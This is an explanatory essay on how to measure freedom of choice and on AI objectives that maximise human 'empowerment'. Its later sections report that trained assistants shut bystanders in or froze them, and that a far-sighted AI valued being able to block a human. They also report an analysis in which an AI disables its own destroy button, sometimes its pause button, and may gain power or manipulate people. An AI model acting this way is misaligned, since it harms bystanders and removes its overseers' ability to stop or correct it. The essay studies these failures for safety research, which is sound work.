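Suppose one person can get to work on a blue train or a red train that differ only in colour, and another can take the blue train or drive. Each has two options, so they have equal freedom if we measure it by counting options, but most people would say the second person has more.

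The independence axiom causes this result. Having only the red train ranks equal to having only the car, so the axiom requires the two sets to remain equal when the blue train is added to each. But the blue train adds a real alternative for someone who has only the car and almost nothing for someone who already has the red train. If colour doesn't matter at all, the expansion axiom fails too, because a second identical train doesn't add a choice.

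A simple repair is to group similar options and count the groups, so that the two trains count as one option and the train and the car count as two. But similarity comes in degrees, and grouping can only treat two options as similar or not.

Another fix is to measure the range, meaning the distance between the two most different options. Suppose one person can catch a bus at 8:00, 8:01 or 8:02, and another at 8:00 or 12:00. The first has more buses, but the second has a range of four hours instead of two minutes. Adding a 10:00 bus leaves the second person's range at four hours, even though that could be the bus they need. Variance, which Du and colleagues used as a proxy for empowerment, is worse, because it falls from 4 to 2.67 square hours when the 10:00 bus is added.

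Empowerment doesn't measure how different outcomes are from each other. Two trains that differ only in colour count as two outcomes if the model includes colour, and as one otherwise.

### Whose preferences matter?

The economist Amartya Sen rejected the no-choice axiom, which says that all sets containing a single option offer equal freedom. He thought it absurd to say that someone who can go home only by hopping on one leg is as free as someone who can go home only by walking normally. He concluded that judgements about freedom have to take preferences into account.

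Economists usually rank a set of options by the one the person likes best. On this view, someone who wants to walk home loses nothing if every other way of getting home becomes unavailable. An assistant using this rule would need to know what the person likes best.

In 1982, Peter Jones and Robert Sugden looked instead at the preferences a reasonable person might have in the same position. They called an option significant if at least one such person would prefer it to everything else in the set. Adding an option should increase freedom if the option is significant and leave it unchanged otherwise. The board of useless switches would therefore add no freedom, since no reasonable person would choose a switch over a room.

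However, these two principles contradict the no-choice axiom:

1. Start with hopping alone and add walking. Every reasonable person prefers walking, so freedom increases.
2. Start with walking alone and add hopping. No reasonable person prefers hopping, so freedom stays the same.
3. Walking alone therefore offers as much freedom as both together, which is more than hopping alone. But the no-choice axiom requires walking alone and hopping alone to tie.

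One of the three must be dropped. Pattanaik and Xu later studied a ranking that counts the options that are best according to at least one reasonable preference. It keeps the no-choice axiom, but adding a significant option can lower the score. Suppose a patient has three treatments, each of which some reasonable person would consider best, so the score is 3. If a cure with no side effects becomes available, everyone prefers it, and the score falls to 1. The fall makes some sense if freedom matters because choosing exercises a person's judgement, since the cure leaves nothing to think about. But an assistant that maximised this score would have a reason to hide the cure.

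The economist James Foster gave up the no-choice axiom instead. Under his rule, one set offers at least as much freedom as another if its best option is at least as good according to every reasonable preference. The cure then increases freedom. But if reasonable people disagree about trains and cars, the rule can't compare a train alone with a car alone, so an assistant would need another rule for such cases.

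Klaus Nehring and Clemens Puppe worked in the opposite direction, from a ranking of sets to the preferences behind it. They assumed that adding options never reduces freedom, and that an option that increases freedom when added to a large set also does so when added to any smaller set within it. Any ranking of finite sets that meets both conditions can be treated as if it came from a list of possible preferences. New options increase freedom exactly when some preference on the list ranks one of them above everything already available.

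Counting options meets both conditions, and a list of preferences that fits it includes, for each option, one that ranks that option first. A designer who counts options therefore treats each one, including hopping home, as something a person might want most. A goal family makes such assumptions explicit, so people can at least argue about them.

### Combining value and breadth

A budget usually allows infinitely many combinations of purchases, so in 2004 Xu proposed ranking budgets by the volume of what a person can afford. With two goods, this is the area of a triangle:

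area = income² / (2 × price of the first good × price of the second good)

Suppose a person has 120 euros, food costs 4 euros a unit and concert tickets cost 10 euros each. The set of combinations the person can afford has an area of 120²/(2 × 4 × 10) = 180. Swapping the two prices leaves the area at 180 but reduces the most food the person can buy from 30 units to 12. Fayard, Pirlot and Tsoukiàs (2025) object in *On compromising freedom of choice and subjective value* that volume does not reflect how much each dimension matters to the person.

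They propose a measure that combines the value of options with their breadth. Each option is a point with a score on several dimensions of well-being, and a function *v* gives the person's value for each point. The measure is

freedom = ∫ φ(*v*(*x*)) d*x*, over every point *x* that some available option equals or beats on all dimensions

The function φ determines how much extra weight high-value points get. If φ is constant, only volume matters. If it rises steeply, the best options matter most. An option that is no better than another on any dimension adds nothing.

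Fayard and colleagues illustrate this with three sets, which we can think of as job offers scored for pay and free time. A job's value is the sum of its two scores. Set A has one job, scored (10, 3). Set B has eight jobs, from (1, 8) and (2, 7) to (8, 1), each with a total of 9. Set C has two jobs, (2, 10) and (5, 5).

| Measure | Set A | Set B | Set C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value of the best job | 13 | 9 | 12 |
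| Volume | 30 | 36 | 35 |
| φ = √*v* | 74.0 | 84.0 | 83.5 |
| φ = *v* | 195 | 204 | 210 |
| φ = *v*² | 1,540 | 1,302 | 1,476 |

Each set ranks first under one of the three weightings at the bottom of the table. The formula makes the trade-off between value and breadth explicit, but someone still has to choose φ, and Fayard and colleagues leave for future work the question of how to learn it from people. An assistant using their measure would need to know what a person values and how much that person cares about having a choice.

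People seem to care about choice for its own sake. Ferreira, Hanaki and colleagues (2025), in *Freedom counts*, surveyed 4,902 people in ten countries about two imaginary patients who needed a low-risk operation and differed only in the hospitals their insurance plans offered. The hospitals were rated for staff and comfort. In each of 15 comparisons, participants judged who had more freedom of choice, which hospital was best and whose plan was better overall.

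Most participants ranked the plans by freedom as if they were counting hospitals. Their overall judgements varied more and usually gave weight to quality. When the best hospital in the plan with more freedom was no better than the best in the other plan, participants still judged the plan with more freedom better overall in 48 per cent of cases. More than 80 per cent of participants did so at least once, but they made so many comparisons that doing so once shows little.

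This is evidence against ranking sets only by their best option, but weak support for maximising options. Participants judged other people's plans, and no plan had more than three hospitals, so the result may not extend to much larger sets. A second hospital may matter much more than a fifty-first. In *Post-AGI Economies*, Perrier (2026) also treats the range of available options as part of people's welfare in a model economy with AI agents.

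### When extra options do harm

No measure in the job table can fall when a person gains an option. But in "Is More Choice Better than Less?", the philosopher Gerald Dworkin argued that people can have good reasons to want fewer options. Choosing takes time, information and effort. Having a choice also makes people responsible for what they choose, and others may pressure them. Suppose an assistant makes it possible for an employee to work from home on Sundays. The employee can ignore the option, but their manager may start asking why they don't use it.

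The effort of deciding can outweigh the benefit of having more options. Suppose each option has a random value between 0 and 1, and examining one reduces the person's gain by 0.02. The best of *k* options is worth *k*/(*k* + 1) on average, so a person who examines all of them gains *k*/(*k* + 1) − 0.02*k*. That is 0.74 with six options, 0.55 with twenty and slightly below zero with fifty. A person who can examine six of the fifty and ignore the rest isn't harmed by the other 44, but someone who feels obliged to check them all is, as is someone who can't find the option they already wanted among the new ones.

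Ferreira and colleagues describe an earlier laboratory experiment in which people valued a menu less than their favourite item on it. They suggest that people may have feared choosing the wrong item from the menu. In their own survey, some participants preferred smaller menus for other people when a mistake would have very bad consequences.

The economist Thomas Schelling showed that giving up options can also be an advantage in dealing with other people. Suppose a night clerk works in a shop with a safe. A robber would gain 10 from the contents but lose 2 by attempting a robbery. If the clerk knows the combination, the robber can force them to open the safe and come out 8 ahead. If the clerk doesn't know it, and the robber knows this, the robber stays away because an attempt would only lose 2. An assistant that taught the clerk the combination would give them another option but also make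 them a target for robbery.

An assistant might foresee this if it modelled the robber and looked far enough ahead. It would then count the options the clerk would lose by being tied up or injured. But if the robber takes the money and leaves, the clerk may have as many options as before, and the measure leaves out the clerk's fear.

Schelling also wrote about people who limit their own later choices, for example by putting an alarm clock out of reach of the bed. Capability-based power can take such temptations into account, but it can still favour keeping them available. Suppose a smoker with cigarettes at home has a 50 per cent chance of quitting if they want to quit, and can always smoke if they want to. Throwing the cigarettes away raises the chance of quitting to 80 per cent and lowers the chance of smoking to 60 per cent. With quitting and smoking as the two goals and ζ = 2, power falls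 from log₂(0.25 + 1) = 0.32 bits to log₂(0.64 + 0.36) = 0 bits. A smoker who wants to quit is better off without the cigarettes, but an assistant that maximised this measure would keep them in the house.

### Wanting to close options

People often want fewer options because they have decided what to do. A novelist choosing among eight possible endings has 3 bits of choice, and publishing the book with one of them reduces that to zero. Marriage closes options by design, and a promise that either partner could freely withdraw would be worth less to both. An assistant that maximised options might keep suggesting new endings to the novelist or advise a couple against marrying.

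In a comment on Cannell's article, Stephen Zhao argues that human empowerment is not a safe target for optimisation. He cites the experiment in which the copilot hovered instead of landing, as well as tourists who take a submarine deep into the ocean and protesters who let others tie them to a tree. He argues that at some point people want to commit to a decision and accept its consequences, even if it leaves them with less power.

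Part of the landing problem comes from how the designer counts the pilot's options. A landing pad isn't an option if the copilot will always override the pilot's attempt to land there. Suppose there are four pads, and the score takes the copilot's own behaviour into account. The pilot then starts the flight with four options if the copilot allows landing and none if it doesn't, so the copilot scores higher by allowing it.

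But the copilot may still have a reason to delay landing. Suppose the designer adds up the score over every step, with 2 bits for each step in the air and 0 after landing, and doesn't discount delayed goals. The copilot then scores 20 bits if it lets the pilot land after 10 steps, and 200 bits if it makes the pilot wait 100 steps.

Cannell replies that the hovering copilot looked only a short way ahead, and that people who seem to give up power are often exchanging one kind for another. The submarine passengers spend money but gain knowledge and a story that may help them socially. He accepts that people sometimes do sacrifice power, as when they eat an expensive meal alone, so he would add a model of short-term wishes.

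Zhao doubts that a designer can easily choose the right horizon. The assistant ignores later benefits if the horizon is too short, and Zhao worries, as Byrnes does, that a long one leads to money that the person never gets to spend. A fixed horizon creates odd cases near the cutoff. Zhao also considers an assistant with two modes, one that increases options and one that helps with a goal, and a separate system to detect when the person has made up their mind. He expects this to bring back many of the difficulties of inferring goals. In simple cases, the person could tell the assistant what they have decided, but an assistant that only maximises options has no reason to treat that decision as final.

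### Protecting people from their own decisions

The best argument for resisting a person's wishes is that they may regret an irreversible decision. Suppose someone wants to burn their old diaries. Burning them is worth 10 if the wish is settled, but there is a 20 per cent chance that the person would regret it, which is worth −30. Burning the diaries now is therefore worth 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 30 = 2 on average. If waiting a month reveals whether the wish is settled and reduces the value by 1, waiting is worth 0.8 × 10 − 1 = 7.

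The economist David Kreps explained the value of flexibility by people's uncertainty about their own future preferences. That uncertainty is a reason for someone who wants to burn their diaries to wait a month, but it stops applying if they still want to burn them when the month is over. An assistant that maximises options would keep objecting, because someone who still has their diaries can read them, keep them or burn them later, and option volume doesn't fall as the person becomes more certain.

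Overriding a person's wishes for their own good is called paternalism. John Stuart Mill opposed it in most cases, but he thought it right to stop someone from stepping onto an unsafe bridge if there was no time to warn them, because they didn't want to fall into the river. He also thought the law shouldn't enforce contracts in which people sell themselves into slavery, because they would be giving up all their later freedom. The bridge argument depends on what the person wants. The slavery argument comes closer to justifying the protection of people's options against their wishes, but it concerns the loss of nearly all freedom, which is far more than someone gives up by landing a spacecraft or finishing a book.

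The hardest case in the discussion of Cannell's article is a person who wants to die. Another commenter, JenniferRM, imagines living for 500 years and then deciding to die, which an AI that maximises her empowerment would try to prevent. She points out that the AI would also try to prevent any smaller reduction in her power. Zhao considers the wish to die the clearest conflict between empowerment and what a person wants. He imagines someone who wants to die, can't, and feels worse and worse.

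Cannell thinks the case supports his proposal. He expects that an AI guided by what people would want if they knew more and had thought for longer would prevent suicide too. He imagines a happy man, Bob, who becomes suicidal after a cosmic ray causes a brain tumour. Bob would have wanted the AI to prevent this, and even after the accident he would probably accept a treatment that removed its effects. More generally, Cannell argues that suffering causes suicidal thinking, and that nearly everyone would choose to end the suffering without dying if they could.

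This is a strong reason to protect someone in a crisis and to offer treatment. But the reason depends on what Bob wanted when he was well and what he would accept now, not on how many options he has. It is weaker for someone with an incurable illness who has wanted to die for years and whose suffering nobody can relieve. As another commenter notes, euthanasia is legal in several countries. Cannell also suggests that an AI that empowers humanity as a whole might accept some suicides because they would barely reduce the total. That reasoning would apply whether or not the person's wish to die was settled.

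## How can one agent's options grow at the expense of others?

An assistant that counts only its user's options can raise its score by taking something scarce, by controlling a passage that other people need, or by giving its user the power to harm them. An AI that enlarges its own options can do the same.

### Taking what others could have used

Yang and colleagues imagine a scheduling assistant that keeps reserving scarce meeting rooms for a manager, which makes it harder for the rest of the team to meet. Suppose eight slots are free next week, and a colleague usually books three of them before the manager decides. The manager then has five to choose from, or 2.32 bits. An assistant that maximises the manager's options would reserve all eight at once, which gives the manager 3 bits and leaves the colleague nothing to book. The manager will use only one slot, so an assistant with the ordinary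 task of arranging one meeting would have reserved one and left the other seven free.

Computing capacity can be scarce in the same way. *Who Owns This Agent?* (2026) describes an operator who means no harm but whose misconfigured price-monitoring agent sends another company's service millions of queries an hour, degrading it for other users.

Jacob Stavrianos, in a project supervised by Alex Turner, studied when one agent's gain must be another's loss. He defines a player's POWER as the most reward the player could expect given what the others do, averaged over the player's possible goals. In a constant-sum game, where the players' rewards always add up to the same total, their POWER adds up to at least that total. It equals the total exactly when the players are in a Nash equilibrium, where each already responds to the others as well as possible.

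Suppose two people each show one side of a coin. One wins a euro if the sides match, and the other wins it if they differ. If both always show heads, the first person has a POWER of 1 because they win every time. The second also has a POWER of 1, because they could win every time by switching to tails. Their POWER adds up to 2, although only one euro is at stake. If both choose heads or tails with equal probability, each has a POWER of 0.5 and the sum is 1. As long as they play this well, neither can gain POWER unless the other loses some. Stavrianos concludes that power becomes scarcer as agents get better at taking their opportunities.

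Most real situations aren't constant-sum. A follow-up, *game theoretic alignment in terms of attainable utility*, reports a partial result that POWER isn't scarce when all players have the same payoff, and suggests that scarcity depends on how closely the players' goals agree. But an assistant that maximises the manager's options ignores goals, so it would reserve all eight slots even if the colleague wanted one for a meeting with the manager.

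### Controlling the way through

An agent can also gain from a position that lets it block others. Harris and simonsdsuo (2022), in *Instrumental convergence*, simulated a human and an AI in a small maze with 31 open squares. The human first learned how best to pursue many random goals while alone in the maze. The AI then learned to pursue its own, unrelated random goals while the human kept its earlier policies. The researchers calculated both agents' POWER for every pair of positions and measured the correlation between them.

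| | Agents can share a square | Agents can't share a square |
|---|---|---|
| Short-sighted agents (γ = 0.1) | −0.54 | −0.45 |
| Far-sighted agents (γ = 0.99) | −0.32 | −0.45 |

A negative correlation means that positions good for the AI tend to be bad for the human. When the agents could get in each other's way, the conflict became weaker for short-sighted agents, because both gained from not standing side by side, but stronger for far-sighted ones. The far-sighted AI had the most POWER when the human was in a dead-end corridor and the AI was close enough to block the way out, so being able to block the human was valuable in itself. The researchers noticed that this effect appeared fairly abruptly as γ rose above about 0.9.

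The experiment makes conflict more likely because the human can't adapt to the AI. Each random goal also assigns a reward to every combination of the two agents' positions, so the AI's reward nearly always depends on where the human is. A delivery robot's goal would usually involve only its parcel, though the robot might still prefer a route that nobody can obstruct.

### Threats that nobody carries out

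Suppose a user can reach four places, and an assistant gives them a remote lock for a colleague's office. The user can now bring about eight outcomes, because they can leave the office locked or unlocked from any of the four places. Their empowerment rises from 2 bits to 3, the same increase as if they had gained access to four new places. It stays at 3 bits even if they never use the lock.

The user can gain even more options by threatening to lock the colleague in. If the colleague would rather run errands than be locked in, the user can send them to any of four places and still go to any of the four. That gives the user 16 possible outcomes, or 4 bits, without anyone locking a door. The colleague's empowerment may not change at all, because they can still walk wherever they like if they accept being locked in afterwards. Measuring empowerment over a longer horizon would reveal the loss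 only if the model predicted that the user would carry out the threat.

A model that recorded only the user's own location would assign no value to the lock, but also none to most of what people do for each other.

Li and Dennis (2023), in *The Benefits of Power Regularization in Cooperative Reinforcement Learning*, measure this kind of exposure by defining one agent's power over another as the reward the other would lose if the first turned hostile for a single step. The measure counts this loss even if the first agent never turns hostile.

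In one game from Li and Dennis, a player chooses between a risky move, which earns 3 or, if the partner attacks, 0, and a safe move, which always earns 2. The partner has a power of 3 over a player who chooses the risky move and no power over one who plays safe. Li and Dennis multiply this power by a weight λ and subtract the result from the player's score. The risky move is then worth 3 − 3λ, so the player chooses the safe one when λ is above 1/3. The penalised score equals the player's average score if the partner turns hostile with probability λ.

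For the colleague in the office, the same idea would count the options the user could take away, whether or not the user is likely to do so. But it would miss slower threats. If the user needed one step to fetch the lock and another to use it, a single hostile step might do no damage.

### What counts as harm to a bystander?

Yang and colleagues measure harm that an assistant actually causes. They add up a bystander's effective empowerment (the information that their actions carry into future states) over an episode, with later steps counting for less, and compare two assistants:

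bystander disempowerment = bystander's total with a reference assistant − bystander's total with the trained assistant

The assistant disempowers the bystander if the result is above zero. The environment and both people's policies stay the same, so the difference comes from the assistant.

How much a robot disempowers a person depends on the reference robot it is compared with. In the corridor with four rooms, suppose the person picks evenly among the places they can reach, and a robot leaves its trolley across the door of room 2 for ten steps. The person can then reach three places instead of four, a loss of 0.42 bits per step. Without a discount, the total loss is about 4.2 bits compared with a robot that does nothing, and about 2.1 bits compared with a robot that moves at random and blocks the door half the time. If the reference robot gives the person the key to room 4, even a robot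 that does nothing disempowers them.

### When trade-offs add up

Some actions help both people, and others help the user but not the bystander. Yang and colleagues call an action a *local tradeoff* if it increases the user's present and future empowerment and reduces the bystander's, compared with what the reference assistant would achieve from the same state. Their theorem gives a condition under which such actions leave the bystander worse off overall:

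η × δ > ε

Here η is the number of extra trade-off actions the trained assistant takes, δ is the minimum loss each one causes the bystander, and ε is the most the bystander could gain from everything else the assistant does differently. Suppose an assistant takes three extra trade-off actions, each causing the bystander to lose at least 0.5 bits, and the other changes in its behavior gain the bystander at most 1 bit. The bystander then loses at least 3 × 0.5 − 1 = 0.5 bits overall.

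The main special case is a bottleneck. Closing a passage is a trade-off action if it shrinks the set of states the bystander can reach, lowers the bystander's empowerment and raises the user's. An assistant that does this often enough meets the condition.

The condition is harder to apply than it looks, because each action's effect is measured over the bystander's whole future, so the same loss can be counted more than once. Suppose an assistant shuts a door and keeps it shut for three steps, and the bystander loses 1 bit per step. Shutting the door removes 3 bits, and keeping it shut on the next step instead of reopening it removes 2. Two actions that each remove at least 2 bits count as 4 in total, but the bystander has lost only 3. The proof puts all remaining differences between the two assistants into ε, so ε must cover the extra bit as well as any real gains. The theorem accounts for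 losses but doesn't predict which assistants will cause them.

### Three agents in a grid

To test whether trained assistants cause such losses, Yang and colleagues built Disempower-Grid, a set of gridworlds with a user, a bystander and an assistant. Boxes stand in people's way. The user and the bystander each earn a point for reaching a goal square, and a new goal then normally appears elsewhere. One person's points never reduce the other's. Both people follow fixed route-planning programs. An assistant that maximises the user's empowerment has no information about either person's goal.

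The researchers varied what the assistant could do, and first studied one example layout for each version.

| Version | What the assistant can do | What happened in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Push/Pull Adjacent | Walk around and push or pull nearby boxes | It freed the user but shut the bystander in a hallway |
| Push Adjacent | Walk around and push nearby boxes | It helped the user less and harmed the bystander about as much |
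| Move Any | Move any box without being present in the grid | It reduced the bystander's empowerment |
| Move Any and Freeze | Also freeze the bystander for four steps | It froze the bystander more often as training went on |

The bystander lost empowerment in all four examples, whichever of the four objectives the assistant had. In the first example, the assistant pushed a box into the hallway and never pulled it back. The user would have gained just as much if the assistant had stepped aside, so the user's and bystander's interests didn't conflict there, but the assistant had no reason to prefer the harmless solution.

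The assistant that could freeze people was rewarded only for the user's empowerment, and it learned to freeze them anyway, probably because a bystander who can't move is less likely to get in the user's way. Assistants without a body also harmed the bystander, so the harm doesn't depend on the assistant blocking a doorway. Restricting an assistant to pushing boxes didn't protect the bystander either, because the assistant could no longer undo its mistakes.

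### How often it happens

Across many randomly generated environments, assistants disempowered the bystander in 27 to 96 per cent of cases. For assistants that maximised the user's empowerment, the rates in the four versions were 27, 31, 43 and 56 per cent. For assistants that inferred the user's goal, they ranged from 49 to 96 per cent. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues quote 27 to 56 per cent for the same work, which matches the results for empowerment alone in the current version.

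Objectives other than option volume can also harm a bystander. For example, an assistant that pursues only one person's goal leaves everyone else out of its score too. Yang and colleagues also found that more capable assistants didn't always disempower bystanders more often, so the ability to move more boxes isn't harmful in itself.

These percentages don't estimate how often assistants would harm people in homes or offices. The program that generated the environments placed boxes around the user at the start and kept the other boxes off the bystander's shortest path. The user therefore had a lot to gain from moving boxes, and the bystander started with freedom that those moves could take away. The percentages also don't show how large the losses were.

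The effect on bystanders depends on the layout. The researchers generated 110 variants of a hand-designed grid with a hallway by moving the goal and a key that people had to collect first. The assistant that maximised empowerment disempowered the bystander in 106 of them. In the other four, the goal was in the hallway, which stopped the assistant from pushing the box there.

### Adding the bystander to the score

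The researchers then trained an assistant to maximise the sum of the user's and the bystander's empowerment. They expected this to fail, but it worked well for the bystander. Of the 106 variants where the original assistant did harm, the new one increased the bystander's empowerment in 52 per cent and made no significant difference to it in the rest.

Across the 106 variants, this change significantly reduced the user's reward and significantly increased the bystander's, compared with the original assistant. In one variant that the researchers examined closely, both people were still better off than with an assistant that acted at random. Whether the user's loss is acceptable depends on how an objective should weigh different people. The method also requires the assistant to know what actions each bystander can take, which Yang and colleagues consider unrealistic when there are many bystanders.

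### Losing influence while every state stays reachable

Yang and colleagues argue that measures of reachability can miss this kind of harm. Suppose two people share an office, and one can set a dial to any of four temperatures. An assistant starts overriding the dial to suit the other person, who is equally likely to want any of the four.

| | Dial works | Overridden half the time | Always overridden |
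|---|---|---|---|
| Temperatures that can occur | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Bystander's chance of getting the one they choose | 100% | 62.5% | 25% |
| Bystander's empowerment | 2 bits | 0.45 bits | 0 bits |

The number of temperatures that can occur stays the same when the dial stops working, because the assistant can still set any of them. For the same reason, an impact penalty based on what the assistant can reach would show no loss.

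Some measures of reachability are still useful. The one in the middle row of the table, how reliably the bystander can reach each temperature, also detects the harm. The errors come from ignoring probabilities and from measuring the wrong agent's abilities. Yang and colleagues support their claim with a diagram and an argument, but didn't run an experiment comparing the two kinds of measure.

### From simulated bystanders to real ones

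Yang and colleagues' experiments also measure something somewhat different from what their definition describes. The definition depends on how people actually behave. The simulated people's moves follow almost entirely from the state, which includes their goals, so under the definition their effective empowerment would be close to zero wherever the boxes were.

The estimation program avoids this by trying each of a person's possible first actions equally often. Everyone, including the assistant, then moves at random, and the program records where the person ends up. The result is still not a channel capacity, because the program doesn't search for the best mix of actions. Since only the first action counts, closing a distant passage barely affects the estimate until the person gets near it.

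The estimate also leaves out what the assistant plans to do next. Until it is standing in the doorway, an assistant that always steps there when the bystander approaches gets the same estimate as one that wanders. Threats don't affect the estimate, because the program records only each person's position.

Unlike the simulated bystanders, real ones could complain or move the box back. Published tests that measure a bystander's loss of options with real people or with language-model assistants are hard to find.

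The closest evidence comes from *Agents of Chaos* (2026), in which twenty AI researchers spent two weeks interacting with language-model agents that had email accounts, file systems and the ability to run commands. Some of the researchers tried to make the agents misbehave. The problems included uncontrolled resource use, denial of service, destructive commands and the partial takeover of a system, all of which could take options away from other people using the same machines. But the study describes eleven cases and doesn't measure anyone's options, so it can't show how often an assistant that serves its user well would leave others with fewer options.

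## Can everyone's options be combined into one fair objective?

An obvious way to protect bystanders is to have an assistant count everybody's options. Jobst Heitzig points out in the discussion of his forum post *My lab's small AI safety agenda* (2024) that the people an AI affects usually want different things, so its goals can't match everyone's. Options seem easier to combine, because two people with opposite goals may both gain from an open door, but the designer still has to choose a rule for combining them, and different rules favour different people.

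### Ten rooms for two people

Suppose a robot assigns each of ten rooms in a building to one of two people, and only that person can enter it. If the robot adds up the rooms each person can enter, a 5–5 split and a 9–1 split both total ten, so it has no reason to prefer either.

Adding bits instead of rooms favours the even split, because bits grow with the logarithm of the number of rooms. Yang and colleagues tested a score of this kind, the sum of the user's and the bystander's empowerment, which van der Heiden and colleagues had proposed in 2020. But a large gain for one person can still make up for leaving the other with almost nothing. In a bigger building, giving one person 30 rooms and the other one room produces a higher sum of bits than giving them five each.

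| Rooms open to each person | Total rooms | Total bits | Heitzig and Potham's aggregate, ξ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 and 5 | 10 | 4.64 | 1.32 |
| 9 and 1 | 10 | 3.17 | −0.15 |
| 30 and 1 | 31 | 4.91 | −0.05 |

The last column comes from an objective that Heitzig and Potham first published in the summer of 2025 and reworked in August 2026:

P = −log₂ Σ 2^(−ξ × I), summed over all people

A person's capability-based power, *I*, is log₂ *k* if they can reliably choose among *k* rooms, so at ξ = 1 each person adds 1/*k* to the sum. The even split gives 1/5 + 1/5 = 0.4, so *P* = −log₂ 0.4 ≈ 1.32. The 9–1 split gives 1/9 + 1 ≈ 1.11, which makes *P* negative.

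The sum measures how much power people lack. Giving a person more rooms shrinks their term, but never below zero. A person with only one room adds 1 to the sum, so P can't rise above 0 however many rooms the other person gets.

### From persons to time to uncertainty

Heitzig and Potham derive the formula from axioms, as they do for individual power. P must depend only on how much power each person has, treat everyone alike, rise whenever anyone's power rises, and satisfy delay invariance, as individual power does. Three kinds of total meet these conditions: one that gives extra weight to the powerful, the plain sum of bits, and one, like P, that gives extra weight to the weak.

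They choose the last kind of total by requiring P to rise when power moves from a stronger person to a weaker one. Another of their axioms, disempowerment focus, alone rules out the other two kinds. It requires P to stay the same when somebody with unlimited power joins the population, whereas under those two kinds the newcomer would make the total infinite.

The next layer combines present and future. If P has one value at each time step *u*, starting from the present step *t*, then

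T = −log₂ Σ γ^(*u*−*t*) × 2^(−η × P at step *u*)

Here γ is the AI's discount, and η controls how strongly the AI avoids ups and downs. Suppose P is either 2 bits in each of two steps, or 0 bits in one and 4 in the other. Both courses average 2 bits, but with η = 1 and no discount, T is 1 for the steady course and −0.09 for the uneven one.

The last layer deals with chance:

L = −log₂ (average of 2^(−ρ × T) over possible futures)

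At ρ = 1, L is 2 if T is certain to be 2 bits, but 0.91 if T is equally likely to be 0 or 4 bits, so the AI prefers the certain outcome. Invariance under delays again leaves three possible formulas at each of these layers. Heitzig and Potham choose the ones that discourage fluctuation and risk because they want the AI to avoid both, so this part of the objective is a design decision and does not follow from the axioms.

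The order of the layers matters too. Suppose one person has nine rooms and the other has one, and the robot can either keep this arrangement for two days or swap their rooms on the second day. P is the same on both days in either case, so the robot has no reason to make them take turns. Heitzig and Potham describe an alternative that first combines each person's power over their lifetime and then combines people. With ξ = 2, the other parameters at 1 and no discount, the alternative's score is −2.02 if the same person is always worse off and −1.30 if they take turns. They kept the original order mostly for practical reasons. For example, it produces a score for each moment that an AI can learn from as it would from an ordinary reward.

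The AI then maximises L softly. Heitzig and Potham also suggest using L as a constraint. The AI would help whoever it works for, but only through actions it doesn't expect to reduce everyone's combined power in the long run. They warn that some constraints of this kind could leave the AI with no permitted action.

### Protecting a person's last choice

The strongest promise in the proposal concerns people who have only one choice left between two things, which is 1 bit. Suppose an AI could take that choice from one person and in return give *k* other people, who also have 1 bit each, as much power as it likes. Heitzig and Potham prove that this never raises P if

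*k* ≤ 2^ξ − 1

Before the change, each of the *k* + 1 people adds 2^(−ξ) to the sum, so the sum is (*k* + 1) × 2^(−ξ), which is at most 1 when *k* meets the condition. Afterwards, the person with no choice adds 1, and the others bring the sum above 1 because nobody's power is infinite. The sum has therefore risen and P has fallen.

At ξ = 1, the value in the 2025 version, the guarantee covers only one beneficiary (*k* = 1). With two beneficiaries, all three people start with two options each, so the sum is 3 × ½ = 1.5. If taking away the third person's last choice gives each beneficiary five options, the sum falls to 1 + 2/5 = 1.4, so the AI would do it. Protecting one person against any gain to a thousand others would require a ξ of about 10, and protecting them against any gain to eight billion others would require about 33.

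Such high values also have a drawback. Suppose one person has two options and a thousand others have eight each. At ξ = 10, the AI would cut the thousand people from eight options to four to give the one person a third. At ξ = 1 it wouldn't come close to doing so, and trade-offs between people with many options are much milder. Heitzig and Potham calculate that taking one option from someone who has many is then acceptable if another person with the same number gains two, or if a person with twice as many gains five.

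They connect the guarantee to the idea of minimal individual rights and acknowledge that their aversion to inequality may seem extreme. But the guarantee is weaker than a right, because it depends on what other people have. If one person has no choice at all, the AI can raise P by giving that person three options and taking away someone else's last choice, whatever the value of ξ.

### What such an AI would do

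Heitzig and Potham predict a range of behaviour from this objective. In the 2026 paper, they prove four of the predictions in very small models and state the others without formal analysis, though they work through an example of each in the 2025 version.

| Predicted behaviour | Support |
|---|---|
| Offers a limited number of options | Proof for one person who makes random mistakes |
| Asks for confirmation | Calculation for one person and an AI that ignores later power |
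| Commits to its plans in advance | Proof for one fully rational person |
| Allows people to pause it but not to destroy it | Approximate and numerical results for one person |
| Follows useful social norms | Conjecture, with a driving example |
| Usually splits resources evenly | Conjecture, with calculations for two people |
| Withholds the means of serious self-harm | Conjecture, with a calculation for one person |
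| Gains power for itself | Conjecture, with an invented example |
| Manipulates what people expect of one another | Conjecture, with an example of two people |

The top four results in the table each involve only one person, so they don't test how the objective combines different people's options.

**Menus.** An AI that maximised empowerment would offer as many options as it could. In Heitzig and Potham's model, people make more mistakes as the menu grows, and the best number of options is about

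(e^β − 1)/(ζ − 1)

Here β describes how accurately the person chooses, and ζ is the preference for reliability in individual power. With β = 3, the person is about 20 times as likely to pick the option they intended as to pick any other given option. At ζ = 2, the AI offers 19 options.

With this menu of 19 options, the person picks the intended one only 53 per cent of the time. With five options they would succeed 83 per cent of the time, but their measured power would fall from 2.40 bits to 1.80. For people who choose fairly accurately, the success rate at the best menu size is always close to 1 − 1/ζ. A designer who wanted people to get what they intended nine times in ten would need a ζ of about 10.

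In the 2026 paper, with a 10 per cent error rate, the person has the most power when the AI asks for confirmation once. In the 2025 version, with the same error rate and discount, the AI asks twice. The 2025 calculation discounts only the rounds that fail, while the 2026 calculation also discounts the round that succeeds. The AI would ask more often if its objective counted the person's later power, because the person keeps the choice for as long as the AI delays.

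Suppose a person wants either task A or task B, and the AI can label two buttons and commit to obeying them. If the AI does this, a fully rational person has 1 bit of power. If the AI simply does A, the person has 0 bits. If it leaves the buttons unlabelled and secretly decides what each will do, the person has to guess, and at ζ = 2 their power is −1 bit. An AI maximizing the person's power therefore labels the buttons. With only a few buttons and many possible goals, it would look for a set of plans that together serve as many goals as possible.

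### Pausing and destroying the AI

The most important result for safety is about an AI that can disable its own pause and destroy buttons. A working pause button gives the person an option worth 1 bit in the model, but the person loses the AI's help while it is paused. Heitzig and Potham conclude that the AI will usually leave the pause button working and disable the destroy button, since destruction makes the loss permanent. It will also disable the pause button if it expects people to pause it too often or considers its help too valuable to lose.

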